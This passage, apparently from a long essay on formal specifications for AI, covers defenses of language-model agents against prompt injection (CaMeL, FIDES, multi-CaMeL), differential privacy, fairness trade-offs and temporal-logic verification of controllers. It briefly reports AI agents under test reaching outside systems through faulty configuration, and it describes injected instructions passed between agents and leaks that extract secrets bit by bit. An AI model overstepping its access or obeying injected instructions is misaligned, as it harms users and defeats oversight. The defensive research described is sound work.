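FIDES plans step by step instead. It hides a tool's result in a variable only if the result would make the context's label more restrictive. The planner can open a variable, but the context then takes on the variable's label, which makes some tools unavailable. The planner can also have the quarantined model answer a question with only "yes" or "no", such as whether an email asks for a meeting. A policy may then allow the agent to act on the answer, because one bit is very unlikely to carry an attacker's instructions.

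### How much these systems guarantee

Neither system guarantees noninterference. CaMeL mainly guarantees control-flow integrity, meaning the agent follows only paths in a plan fixed by trusted information. Untrusted data can still determine which of those paths it takes.

FIDES enforces a condition called explicit secrecy. Let $g$ be the combined effect on stored data of the steps the agent actually took, and write $d_1 =_L d_2$ when two sets of stored data agree on every public entry. The condition is:

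$$d_1 =_L d_2 \;\Rightarrow\; g(d_1) =_L g(d_2)$$

This condition prohibits an agent from copying a secret into a public message. It still allows the agent to send a harmless message only when a secret number is high, although anyone who sees the message can infer something about the number. Costa and colleagues chose this condition over full noninterference because the stronger condition would in effect prohibit an agent from writing anything public once it had read a secret.

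Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found leaks in CaMeL's tracking. Suppose a variable starts as "yes" and a program changes it to "no" only if an account balance is low. When the balance is high, the assignment never runs, so the interpreter does not label the variable secret, even though its value reveals that the balance is high. Noninterference compares two runs, so a monitor that follows only one can miss a leak.

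Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents and proved a form of noninterference for every program in it, including agents that write and run code. A proof assistant, software that checks each step of a proof, verified the theorem. The theorem allows a secret to affect whether a run finishes, which can leak one bit per run. This leak is usually tolerable, but CaMeL's interpreter sits inside a loop that retries failed attempts, which an attacker could use to extract a secret bit by bit.

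The guarantees can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected several agents, each protected by CaMeL, and one passed a summary of outside data to another. The second agent treated the whole message, including an injected instruction, as its user's request. The researchers prove that, under a mild assumption about what users can request, no system of two or more such agents has control-flow integrity if any of its tools returns untrusted data. Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately and rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. On their benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with separately protected agents and never with multi-CaMeL.

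A policy has no effect outside the system that enforces it. In 2026, AI agents under test reached outside systems through faulty configuration, which shows that stating a policy correctly does not guarantee that it is enforced.

### The price in completed tasks

Most of the evidence comes from AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack settings, with a set of prompt-injection attacks. Costa and colleagues ran it with OpenAI's GPT-4o. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against any agent with policy checks. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed without attacks.

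| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES recovers part of the loss in three of the four settings, but in banking and Slack it still completes only about half as many tasks as the unprotected agent. Some of these failures are intended. For example, many banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy forbids. Others are the model's mistakes, such as mixing up variable names, and a stronger model makes fewer of them. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks, up from 41 percent.

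Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces task completion vary with the setup. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, while the SecureClaw system completed 59. *Kairos* (2026) also found that CaMeL completed fewer than half of ordinary tasks. Both papers present competing systems, and SecureClaw's comparison used an adapted version of CaMeL, so these figures may somewhat understate how many tasks CaMeL can complete. But Garby and colleagues also report that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halves the number of tasks it completes.

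Peters-Gill and colleagues left the data policies off and measured only the effect of planning in advance. On AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of multi-step professional tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average. The planner has to write code to process a tool's output before receiving any, so the researchers first had to document the format of every output.

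These comparisons may exaggerate the loss of usefulness. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) that many real agents ask a person to approve each consequential action, while benchmarks let the unprotected agent act freely. They measured how many AgentDojo tasks an agent could complete without human approval. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action completed 24.3 percent, FIDES completed 50.1 percent, and their own system, PRUDENTIA, completed 59.1 percent. PRUDENTIA gives the FIDES planner information about the labels and policies so that the planner can avoid steps that a check would block.

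### Who assigns the labels

People write the rules that assign labels. For AgentDojo, Costa and colleagues labeled each email as readable by its sender and recipients. They labeled a data field untrusted if any attack in the benchmark targeted that kind of field. This works for an experiment, but a company can't list future attacks, so it would have to use a rule based on origin, such as treating the body of every outside email as untrusted.

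Once people have written such a rule, they don't have to read each new email. Software can record where text came from, but deciding whether the text is malicious takes judgment, so the rule uses origin as an imperfect proxy for trustworthiness. CaMeL and FIDES both treat the user's own messages as trusted, so an instruction hidden in text that a user pastes from a web page is labeled trusted too.

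The rules need upkeep because every new tool needs a policy. *SPA* (2026) warns that systems with richer policies depend on people writing each tool's policy correctly and completely. But people mostly have to make these choices only once for each tool and data source.

### Who decides when to release a secret

Noninterference allows no exceptions, but useful systems need some. A login page has to reject wrong passwords, so its output depends on the correct password, which is secret. Security researchers call a permitted release of secret data declassification. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes both declassification and its counterpart, endorsement, which lets a system treat selected untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose.

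People can decide some releases of information once, in advance, such as allowing a login page to reveal whether a password guess was right and nothing else. *Agent libOS* (2026) notes that researchers classify release policies by what a system may release, who may release it, where and when. A limit on the amount of information released is easy to state, but it doesn't measure sensitivity, because a single bit can reveal whether a patient has HIV.

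Other releases depend on the circumstances. FIDES can let an agent send secret data to someone not on the list of readers if the agent chose the action in a trusted context, on the assumption that the user intended the release when making the request. Kolluri and colleagues let PRUDENTIA ask the user to endorse an untrusted email, so one approval can cover ten tasks listed in it. They deliberately gave it no similar option for secrets, because whether a release is appropriate is "often highly dependent on the situation". A person has to approve each action that would release secrets. For example, a hospital may want its agent to give a patient's records to an unfamiliar doctor in an emergency, but not to a stranger who only claims to be one.

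Frequent requests for approval lead to confirmation fatigue, in which people begin to approve actions without considering them. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) hands the decision to a separate language-model call, which compares the protected records with the proposed output and permits the release only if it judges them unrelated in meaning. Leakage was very low in tests, but the paper notes that the model's errors could expose private data. The labels still determine when the model must make this judgment, but no theorem covers the judgment. *Agent libOS* lets such classifiers block a release or refer it to someone else, but not approve it.

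## Differential privacy as a formal definition of a human value

A hospital that publishes how many of its patients smoke cannot satisfy noninterference, because the number depends on the patients' records. Differential privacy is a weaker condition that useful statistics can meet. It requires that no single record change the probability of any result by much.

Cynthia Dwork and three co-authors introduced the idea in 2006. Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues (2006), in *Our Data, Ourselves*, then stated the slightly looser version that most people use now. Let $M$ be a procedure that uses some randomness to turn a dataset into a result. It is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for all datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one row and every set $S$ of possible results,

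$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

*Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2016) explains that this definition guarantees an attacker learns essentially the same things from the result whether or not your record was in the data, whatever the attacker already knows. The guarantee is stronger when $\varepsilon$ is smaller. $\delta$ allows for rare events in which the guarantee fails. It has to be tiny, because a procedure that picks one of $n$ people at random and publishes their whole record meets the definition with $\varepsilon=0$ and $\delta=1/n$.

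Randomized response, an old survey technique, shows how the definition works. Suppose a survey asks people whether they have cheated on their taxes. Each person answers truthfully with probability 3/4 and gives the opposite answer with probability 1/4. A cheat says "yes" with probability 3/4, and anyone else with probability 1/4. The ratio is 3, so $\varepsilon=\ln 3$, about 1.1, and $\delta=0$. If you put the chance that your neighbor cheated at 50 percent, a "yes" raises your estimate to 75 percent. The survey can still be used to estimate how many people cheated, because if a share $p$ cheated, the expected share of "yes" answers is $1/4+p/2$. If 40 percent say "yes", about 30 percent cheated.

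The protection weakens with repetition. If your neighbor answers the same question ten times, with fresh randomness each time, and says "yes" every time, the odds that the true answer is "yes" grow by a factor of $3^{10}=59{,}049$. Someone who was 1 percent sure would become 99.8 percent sure.

### Composition, post-processing and private training

That arithmetic is an example of composition. Dwork, Kenthapadi and colleagues proved that $T$ uses of an $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ procedure are together at worst $(T\varepsilon, T\delta)$-private, even if each question depends on the earlier answers. The same sum appears when chatbots are trained on people's judgments of which of two answers is better. In *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (2026), the privacy loss for those judgments grows linearly with the number of passes through the data.

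The guarantee also survives post-processing, meaning that no computation on the result alone can weaken it. Any further computation only groups the possible results into sets, and the inequality already covers every set. If a developer trains a model with differential privacy, the guarantee also covers every answer the model gives.

The standard way to train a network privately changes how training combines gradients. An example's gradient is the direction and size of the change to the weights that would most reduce the error on that example. Ordinary training averages the gradients and applies the result, so an unusual example with a very large gradient can leave a clear trace in the weights. Private training first clips the gradients, shrinking any that are longer than a limit $C$ to length $C$. With $C=1$, the gradient $(3,4)$, which has length 5, becomes $(0.6,0.8)$. It then adds up the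 clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to $C$, and divides by the number of examples. Clipping limits how much one example can change the weights, and the noise hides a change of that size.

The noise does not grow with the number of examples in a batch, so developers use very large batches to reduce its relative effect. Adding up $\varepsilon$ over 100,000 training steps would give a total too large to be useful, so developers calculate a tighter bound, which also uses the fact that the examples at each step are chosen at random.

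### How good a replacement it is

By Carnap's criteria for explication, differential privacy is exact, simple and unusually fruitful. Its definition is one inequality with two parameters. Private procedures combine predictably, so programmers can build complicated ones from simple ones and know the total privacy loss. Browser makers have used differential privacy to collect usage data, and the paper that introduced it won the 2017 Gödel Prize, a major award in theoretical computer science.

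Differential privacy won acceptance partly because competing definitions had clear flaws. For example, k-anonymity requires that each published record look the same as at least $k-1$ others. If all $k$ people have the same disease, anyone who knows you are among them learns your diagnosis. Another early definition measured privacy by the amount of noise and ignored what an attacker might already know about the population. Researchers had proved in 2003 that overly accurate answers to too many questions allow an attacker to rebuild almost the whole database. Differential privacy needs no assumption about the attacker's knowledge, and its users can publish their method because the protection comes from the random numbers.

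Differential privacy is weakest in how closely it matches the everyday concept of privacy. The definition limits the effect of including one record, but people who want privacy usually want to keep others from finding something out.

### Three hard cases

The computer scientists Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala pressed this objection in 2011, using correlated records as an example. Suppose a clinic publishes the number of infected people in a household of ten, plus random noise calibrated to $\varepsilon=0.5$. Adding or removing one infected person changes the probability of any published result by a factor of at most $e^{0.5}$, about 1.65. But if the disease is so contagious that either all ten have it or none do, the true count is 0 or 10, and the probability of a result can differ between those cases by a factor of $e^{5}$, about 148. Someone who guesses "all infected" when the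 published number exceeds 5 and "none infected" otherwise will be right 96 percent of the time.

The guarantee still holds in the sense that leaving out Bob's record would not have protected him, since his nine relatives' records reveal his illness. Defenders of the definition can fairly say that it was never meant to guarantee more, but Bob's illness is no longer secret. Treating the household as one row would fix this case, but it would require ten times as much noise, and the clinic would have to know which records are correlated.

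This problem is much worse for text, because one person's secret can appear in many people's messages. Brown, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?*, imagine that Alice texts Bob about her divorce, and Bob mentions it to Charlie. User-level differential privacy limits how much removing all of Alice's messages can change the trained model, but Bob's messages contain her secret too. When $k$ people's data contain a secret, the guarantee for that secret weakens from $\varepsilon$ to $k\varepsilon$. More than 300 journalists discussed the Panama Papers, a leak about offshore companies, for over a year before publication. Even at a strict $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 per person, the guarantee for 300 people allows the probability of an output to change by a factor of $e^{30}$, about ten trillion, which is no protection.

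Brown and colleagues acknowledge that leakage in practice is often well below what the bound permits. They write that the protected unit would ideally be the secret itself, but then someone would have to decide where each secret begins and ends, and whether, for example, a question about custody of the children reveals the divorce. Differential privacy was meant to avoid such case-by-case judgment. They conclude that developers should train language models only on text whose writers intended it for the public.

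Dwork, McSherry and colleagues imagine a study that finds a link between smoking and lung disease. An attacker who knows that Alice smokes can now infer that she is at high risk, and an insurer might charge her more. The study would have found the link without her data, so this is not a loss of privacy under differential privacy. This seems right, because a definition that forbade such findings would forbid medical research. Alice may still be worse off, and only a rule about what insurers may do with the finding would help her.

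### Who chooses ε: the 2020 census

Dwork, McSherry and colleagues call $\varepsilon$ "a parameter chosen by policy". The US Census Bureau has had to choose a value for it. The Bureau publishes counts for areas as small as a city block, broken down by race and age. According to NPR's *A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data* (2026), its officials worried that faster computers and wider access to voter registration lists made people in these tables easier to identify. In December 2018 the Bureau announced that it would use differential privacy for the 2020 count.

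In April 2021 the Census Bureau released two trial datasets, with $\varepsilon=4.5$ and $\varepsilon=12.2$, according to the California Department of Finance's *Disclosure Avoidance Through Differential Privacy*. The Bureau aimed to report the largest racial or ethnic group's share to within 5 percentage points at least 95 percent of the time in every area with 500 or more people. Data users asked for more accurate counts of tribal areas, small places, and race and ethnicity. In June, the Census Bureau (2021) announced that a policy committee had raised the total $\varepsilon$ to 19.61, with 17.14 for data on people and 2.47 for data on housing.

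The worst-case factor $e^{\varepsilon}$ is 90 for the first trial, about 200,000 for the second and about 330 million for the final setting. The real risk to any person is probably far smaller, but a bound of 330 million guarantees little by itself. The committee had decided that accurate figures for small communities were worth the weaker guarantee. PRB's *10 Things to Know About Privacy Protections in the 2020 Census* explains that the Bureau published each state's total population without noise. The noise therefore could not affect how many seats in Congress each state received, though it could affect where states drew their districts.

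In 2021, a court dismissed Alabama's lawsuit over the use of differential privacy in the 2020 census. America First Legal, a group co-founded by Trump's adviser Stephen Miller, later sued to bar the method from the 2030 census and have the 2020 figures revised, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuits by Trump allies could shape how the 2030 census is done* (2026). Columbia Gorge News reported that Benjamin Osborne of the Center for Renewing America, a conservative policy group, accused the government of replacing real communities with "statistical fiction".

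The Department of Commerce banned the method in June 2026. Its *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) prohibits "noise infusion" in any statistical product of the Census Bureau. The preferred alternative is coarsening, such as rounding or grouping, and the Bureau may withhold figures only as a last resort. According to The Census Project's *Standard Deviations* (2026), Bureau leaders interpret the ban as also covering data swapping, the main protection in the 2010 census. The ban has already reduced and delayed data releases. *Federal Policy Will Limit the Public Data Available to NC Communities* (Quinterno, 2026) reports that the Bureau has indefinitely delayed the 2025 results of a large annual survey. The dispute was still going on in October 2026, when *Counted* (Hardy, 2026) listed further proposed changes to privacy protection for 2030.

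No theorem could have determined whether the committee should prefer 19.61 to 4.5, or whether the Commerce Department should prefer less detail to more noise. Data Foundation's *Department of Commerce's Order on Disclosure Avoidance* describes the order as partly a policy choice about acceptable risk, and cautions that such choices can be hidden in technical work. These are still one-time choices, because software added the noise once the committee had set its numbers. The 2003 result about overly accurate answers applies to the Bureau whatever the Commerce Department orders, so an agency that can't add noise has to publish fewer or vaguer figures to protect the same information.

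### What private training costs a language model

VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, was the largest open-weight model trained with differential privacy from the start when Google released it in 2025. *VaultGemma* (2025) gives its guarantee as $\varepsilon\le 2.0$ and $\delta\le 1.1\times10^{-10}$. The protected unit is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, which are words or parts of words. Leaving $\delta$ aside, someone who thought a given sequence was equally likely to be in or out of the training data could become at most 88 percent sure by studying the model.

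The choice of unit matters here as much as $\varepsilon$ does. The training mixture contained some documents up to seven times, and the guarantee treats each copy as a separate unit. For a short document with seven copies, the bound is therefore $\varepsilon=14$, a factor of $e^{14}$, or about 1.2 million. The 13 trillion tokens of training data would fill about 13 billion sequences, so $\delta$ is slightly more than one over the number of sequences. A procedure that published one sequence at random would therefore also satisfy the stated guarantee, although clipping and noise do nothing like that.

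The team also tested for memorization. They gave each model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. Every ordinary Gemma model reproduced some of its training data, but VaultGemma reproduced none that they could detect.

The table compares VaultGemma with Gemma 3, an ordinary model of the same size, and with GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The figures are the percentages of questions each model answered correctly on easy school science (ARC-E), how a passage continues (HellaSwag) and trivia (TriviaQA).

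| Model | ARC-E | HellaSwag | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaultGemma, 1 billion parameters | 51.8 | 39.1 | 11.2 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 71.3 | 61.0 | 39.8 |
| GPT-2, 1.5 billion | 51.1 | 47.9 | 6.0 |

The paper concludes that private training today yields models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. The gap is widest on trivia, which makes sense because a rare fact may appear in only a few sequences, and private training limits what the model can learn from any one of them.

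Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that a private model produces falsehoods instead of just containing less information. They trained GPT-J, an older model with 6 billion parameters, further on Wikipedia articles, with and without differential privacy. They then had it write articles and checked each claim against the originals. On recent AI topics, 37.7 percent of the claims were correct without privacy, 33.8 percent at $\varepsilon=16$ and 31.6 percent at $\varepsilon=8$. GPT-J without the further training scored 32.9 percent, so at the stricter setting the model gained nothing measurable from the new articles. The drop at $\varepsilon=16$ was not statistically significant on these topics, but it was on science articles, and human raters also found more errors in the private model's text. In a separate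 test, a fact had to recur several times before a private model learned it. VaultGemma's articles were also less accurate than those of ordinary Gemma models.

Some of this sacrifice may be unnecessary. Private training protects against an attacker who holds the model's weights, but most companies let users see only the model's answers. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) develops this objection, which doesn't apply to VaultGemma because anyone can download its weights.

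### Fairness, where exact definitions conflict

In 2016, a public dispute over COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, involved two competing exact definitions of fairness. The news organization ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants because, among defendants who did not reoffend, it gave high scores to Black defendants more often. The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant the same risk whatever the defendant's race.

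In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that these conditions almost never hold together. Suppose a program gives everyone a score of 80 or 20 percent, and the scores are calibrated in both groups, meaning that 80 percent of people with the high score reoffend and 20 percent of those with the low score do. The groups differ only in their overall rate of reoffending.

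| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 50 of 100 | 32 of 100 |
| High scorers who reoffend | 40 of 50 | 16 of 20 |
| Low scorers who reoffend | 10 of 50 | 16 of 80 |
| Non-reoffenders with a high score | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Reoffenders with a low score | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

Among people who will not reoffend, those in group A are more than three times as likely to get a high score as those in group B.

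A better program could not avoid this unless it were perfect. Let $p$ be the share of a group that reoffends, $x$ the average score of those who don't, and $y$ the average score of those who do. If the scores are calibrated, the group's average score equals $p$:

$$(1-p)\,x+p\,y=p \quad\text{and therefore}\quad \frac{x}{1-y}=\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If $x$ and $y$ are the same in both groups, then $p$ must be the same. The only exception is perfect prediction, where $x=0$ and $y=1$ and the fraction on the left is undefined.

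A legislature could pick one of these conditions in advance, so fairness passes the same test as privacy. The dispute over 4.5 and 19.61, however, was about one number in a formula both sides could share, and a dataset that meets the stricter setting also meets the looser one. In the COMPAS dispute, people disagreed about the formula itself, and a program that satisfies one side's condition will usually violate the other's.

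For other values, then, writing an exact definition may be easier than agreeing on one. Critics who want a different setting can negotiate over a number, but if they want a different formula, a proof may show that no system can satisfy both sides, and someone still has to choose between them. Differential privacy avoided much of this trouble by covering a narrow part of privacy and leaving the rest to laws and other safeguards. However, people may mistake this partial protection for a complete one. *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (2026) warns that someone might use a differential privacy guarantee to justify deploying a model without further review, although the guarantee covers neither fairness nor the safety of what the model writes.

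## Temporal-logic rules for learned controllers

Most safety rules for cars and robots are trace properties, so one bad run proves a violation, whereas differential privacy and fairness conditions compare datasets or groups of people. Because these safety rules depend on the order and timing of events, engineers write them in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary true-or-false logic. They can apply the rules to learned controllers, which are neural networks that repeatedly receive measurements and choose an action after each one.

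### Always, eventually and until

The best-known version, linear temporal logic (LTL), builds formulas from atomic propositions and a few operators. $G\,\varphi$ ("always") means that $\varphi$ holds now and at every later moment. $F\,\varphi$ ("eventually") means that it holds now or at some later moment. $\varphi\,U\,\psi$ ("until") means that $\psi$ holds at some moment and $\varphi$ holds at every moment before that. Schön, Banse and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI*, give the example of a robot that, whenever it is at street 5, must stay out of parking lot 2 until it reaches house 4:

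$$G\,(\text{street}_5 \Rightarrow (\neg\,\text{lot}_2\ U\ \text{house}_4))$$

LTL has no clock. The formula $G(\text{pedestrian}\Rightarrow F\,\text{stopped})$ requires the car to stop eventually, and no finite recording can prove a violation, because the car might still stop later. Extensions of LTL attach a time interval to the operator. "Whenever a pedestrian is on the crossing, the car stops within two seconds" then becomes:

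$$G\,(\text{pedestrian} \Rightarrow F_{[0,2]}\ \text{stopped})$$

This formula permits something its author probably did not intend. A car that stops for an instant and then drives on into the pedestrian satisfies it. A better version requires the car to stay stopped until the crossing is clear:

$$G\,(\text{pedestrian} \Rightarrow F_{[0,2]}\,(\text{stopped}\ U\ \neg\,\text{pedestrian}))$$

Even this version has a flaw, because "until" requires the pedestrian to leave eventually. A car that waits forever for a pedestrian who never leaves therefore violates the rule. For such cases, engineers use "weak until", which drops that requirement.

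The rule may also be impossible to obey. If full braking slows a car by 6 m/s every second, the car needs more than two seconds to stop from any speed above 12 m/s (43 km/h). No controller can satisfy the formula if the car is going faster than that when someone steps onto the crossing.

### A margin instead of a yes or no

Signal temporal logic replaces atomic propositions with inequalities about measured quantities. For example, "stopped" might become "speed is at most 0.1 m/s". Each formula then has a numerical margin as well as a truth value. The margin is positive if the run satisfies the rule and negative if it violates the rule.

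For the rule "the distance is always above 5 m" and the readings 9, 7, 5.5 and 6, the differences from 5 are 4, 2, 0.5 and 1. "Always" takes the smallest of these, since the rule is only as safe as its worst moment:

$$\min(9-5,\ 7-5,\ 5.5-5,\ 6-5)=0.5$$

"Eventually" takes the largest difference instead, so the rule "the distance is above 8 m at some point" has a margin of 1 on the same readings. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, and "or" takes the larger.

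A margin of 0.5 m means that every reading could be wrong by just under half a meter without changing the verdict, but it doesn't cover the time between readings. A car that closes in at 10 m/s and takes ten readings a second moves a meter between them. Margins can also mislead when a rule combines different units. A distance margin of 0.5 m counts as smaller than a speed margin of 2 m/s, but the same distance recorded as 50 cm counts as larger, so an engineer has to choose one scale for each quantity.

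### Three ways to enforce a rule

Suppose the same car must never reach an occupied crossing. The car is 30 m from the crossing and moving at 15 m/s, and its controller chooses an action every half second.

A shield is a program that checks each action before the car carries it out. Before the trip, an engineer works out which states are safe, meaning that full braking would still stop the car in time. At speed $v$ the braking distance is $v^2/12$, so at 15 m/s the car needs 18.75 m to stop. If the controller proposes to accelerate by 2 m/s², the shield predicts that half a second later the car will be 22.25 m away at 16 m/s and need 21.3 m to stop, so it lets the action through. If the controller proposes the same action again, the car would be 14 m away at 17 m/s and need 24.1 m, so the shield brakes instead. This leaves the car 15 m away with a braking distance of 14.1 m.

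If the shield's world model is right, the rule holds whatever the controller proposes, so nobody has to verify the network. If the model is wrong, the rule can fail. On a wet road where the brakes can slow the car by only 4 m/s², it needs 32 m to stop from 16 m/s, so the shield's first decision would already have led to a crash. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, also point out that a shield can be slow when it must search for a safe action under several constraints, and that the action it substitutes may be a poor choice for the robot's task.

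A barrier function gives each state a number that is zero or more only when the state is safe. For this car, it can be the distance left over after full braking:

$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{12}$$

The controller must keep $h$ from falling too fast. The usual condition is $\dot h \ge -\alpha h$, where $\dot h$ is the rate of change of $h$ and $\alpha$ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. As $h$ approaches zero, the permitted rate of decrease also approaches zero, so $h$ never becomes negative. For the car, the condition limits the acceleration $a$:

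$$a \le 6\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v}-1\right)$$

At 30 m and 15 m/s, $h$ is 11.25. With $\alpha=1$ the car must decelerate at 1.5 m/s² or more, whereas with $\alpha=2$ it may accelerate at up to 3 m/s². When $h$ reaches zero, the car must brake fully.

An engineer can use this inequality as a filter, much like a shield, or a verifier can try to prove that the trained network satisfies it in every state. Because the inequality concerns a single moment, such a proof covers trips of any length. Finding a suitable $h$ is easy for one car on a straight road but hard for a walking robot.

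Reachability analysis, which needs no such function, starts from a set of possible states, computes a set that contains every state the system could be in one step later, and repeats this up to a time limit. The rule holds if none of these sets contains an unsafe state. Suppose a car starts 30 to 32 m away at 10 to 11 m/s, and bounds on its network show that it will brake at 5 to 6 m/s². Half a second later, the car is 25.1 to 27.75 m away and moving at 7 to 8.5 m/s.

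That box contains states that no real run can produce. Only the slowest car with the hardest braking can still be 27.75 m away, and it would be moving at 7 m/s, not 8.5 m/s. These extra states accumulate from step to step, so an analysis may report a possible collision that cannot happen. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a 2026 survey, identifies these errors as a common weakness of early tools for neural networks. The computation required also rises steeply with the number of quantities in the state. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) tries to reduce it by combining the forward calculation with a backward one.

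### A proof about a complete system

Closed-loop verification covers the controller together with a model of the vehicle, since each action changes what the controller measures next. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a tool for this. It bounds the vehicle's equations using the same form of bounds as for the network, so it can analyze many time steps as one large network. Where the bounds are too loose, it uses branch and bound.

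One of their tests is an adaptive cruise control. The state consists of the position, speed and acceleration of two cars. The car in front starts 79 to 100 m ahead at about 32 m/s and then brakes. The network that controls the car behind has five layers of 20 ReLU units, and its rule is to keep a gap of at least 10 m plus 1.4 seconds of travel at its current speed:

$$G\,(x_{\text{lead}} - x_{\text{own}} \ge 10 + 1.4\,v_{\text{own}})$$

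CLIPPER took half a second to prove the rule for 50 steps of 0.1 seconds each, from every starting state in the given ranges. Four other tools took between 10 and 111 seconds, and a fifth reached no conclusion.

The test set contained 12 problems, and simulations indicated that the specification was false in four. CLIPPER certified six of the remaining eight. No tool solved the other two, which involved a quadrotor with 12 state variables and a spacecraft docking maneuver. The proofs are also narrow in scope. The cruise-control result, for example, covers only five seconds of a model that updates every tenth of a second instead of continuously.

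The cruise controller also receives the exact gap and speeds as numbers, unlike a car that has to find a pedestrian in a camera image.

### Grounding: who decides that there is a pedestrian?

LTL's link to the world is a labeling function, which maps each state of the system to the atomic propositions that are true in it. In a mathematical model, the engineer simply defines this function. On the road, a trained classifier has to supply "a pedestrian is on the crossing" from camera images. The rule that the car enforces is then:

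$$G\,(\text{detector reports a pedestrian} \Rightarrow F_{[0,2]}\ \text{stopped})$$

A controller can satisfy this formula perfectly while the car runs someone over. Suppose the detector misses 1 percent of pedestrians, meaning that it fails to report them in time for the car to stop. Over 100 independent encounters, the chance of at least one miss is:

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

A proof about the controller does not change this number, because the controller already follows the rule every time. For the chance of at least one miss in 100 encounters to fall to 1 percent, the detector could miss only about one pedestrian in 10,000. A developer would need about 30,000 test encounters without a miss to be 95 percent confident that the miss rate is that low.

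Real misses are not independent and may cluster at night or in rain. Clustering lowers the chance that a typical set of 100 encounters contains a miss, but raises the danger for people who walk in those conditions. Some misses do no harm because the pedestrian steps back or another driver stops.

People must also decide whether "pedestrian" includes a cyclist pushing a bicycle, a child on a scooter, or someone with one foot on the road. They can settle many such cases in advance, but they will not think of all of them. What the network learns from labeled training images settles the rest only implicitly.

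### Specification networks

One response is to let a reference network, like the earlier one for helpfulness, define "pedestrian" in the formula. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, call it a specification network. Their own example is a stop sign, which nobody can describe pixel by pixel. If $g$ is a network trained to detect stop signs and $f$ is the network that drives the car, the rule becomes:

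$$g(x)=\text{yes} \;\Rightarrow\; f(x)=\text{decelerate}$$

Here $x$ is any camera image, so the proof covers images that nobody has collected. The paper recommends training $g$ on different data and, preferably, with a different architecture, so the two networks are less likely to make the same mistakes. It also suggests that regulators or testing bodies such as Germany's TÜV could supply reference networks.

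The researchers tried this on handwritten digits and ten types of German traffic sign, with the sign images shrunk to 16 by 16 pixels. The networks were tiny, with three hidden layers of 5 to 12 units. The rule was that if $g$ recognizes a given class, $f$ must output that class. It held for all the traffic-sign networks, possibly because of the low resolution. For the digits, the verifier found a counterexample in every case it finished. A counterexample may look like noise to a person, so the researchers also tested rules that apply only to images resembling the training data, using another network to determine which images qualified.

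If the rule holds, the driving network can fail to brake only for signs that $g$ misses. A regulator could therefore test one reference network very thoroughly, and the result would carry over to every car that passes the proof. But the earlier arithmetic still applies. If the reference network misses 1 percent of pedestrians, the proof allows a 63 percent chance of at least one miss in 100 encounters. A good pedestrian detector is also likely to be much larger than these test networks, and the verification problem includes both $g$ and $f$.

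### Rules for the whole system

Another response is to leave the detector out of the rule, as the emergency-brake formula from Seshia and colleagues does. This better captures what people want, because a missed obstacle counts as a violation.

But the engineer's world model must then include the camera. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) describes an attempt to do this for the emergency braking system of a vehicle approaching a stopped obstacle. The researchers replaced the camera with a generative network whose inputs are the distance to the obstacle and four numbers representing variation between images. They joined this network to the controller and the equations of motion, and checked up to three control steps at once because larger combinations took too long to analyze.

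Akinwande and colleagues divided the possible distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. In 3,868 of these, simulations found no collision, but the verifier could not rule one out. Even a complete proof would cover only the images that the generative network can produce, so it would not cover fog or an obstacle of an unfamiliar shape if the network never produces them.

A rule for the whole system therefore moves the grounding problem from the formula to the world model. An engineer who includes a realistic detector in that model, with a 1 percent miss rate, can at best prove a statement about probabilities. (Safety rules that cover the state of the whole world, instead of one road, need a far larger model.)

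### Rules over raw sensor readings

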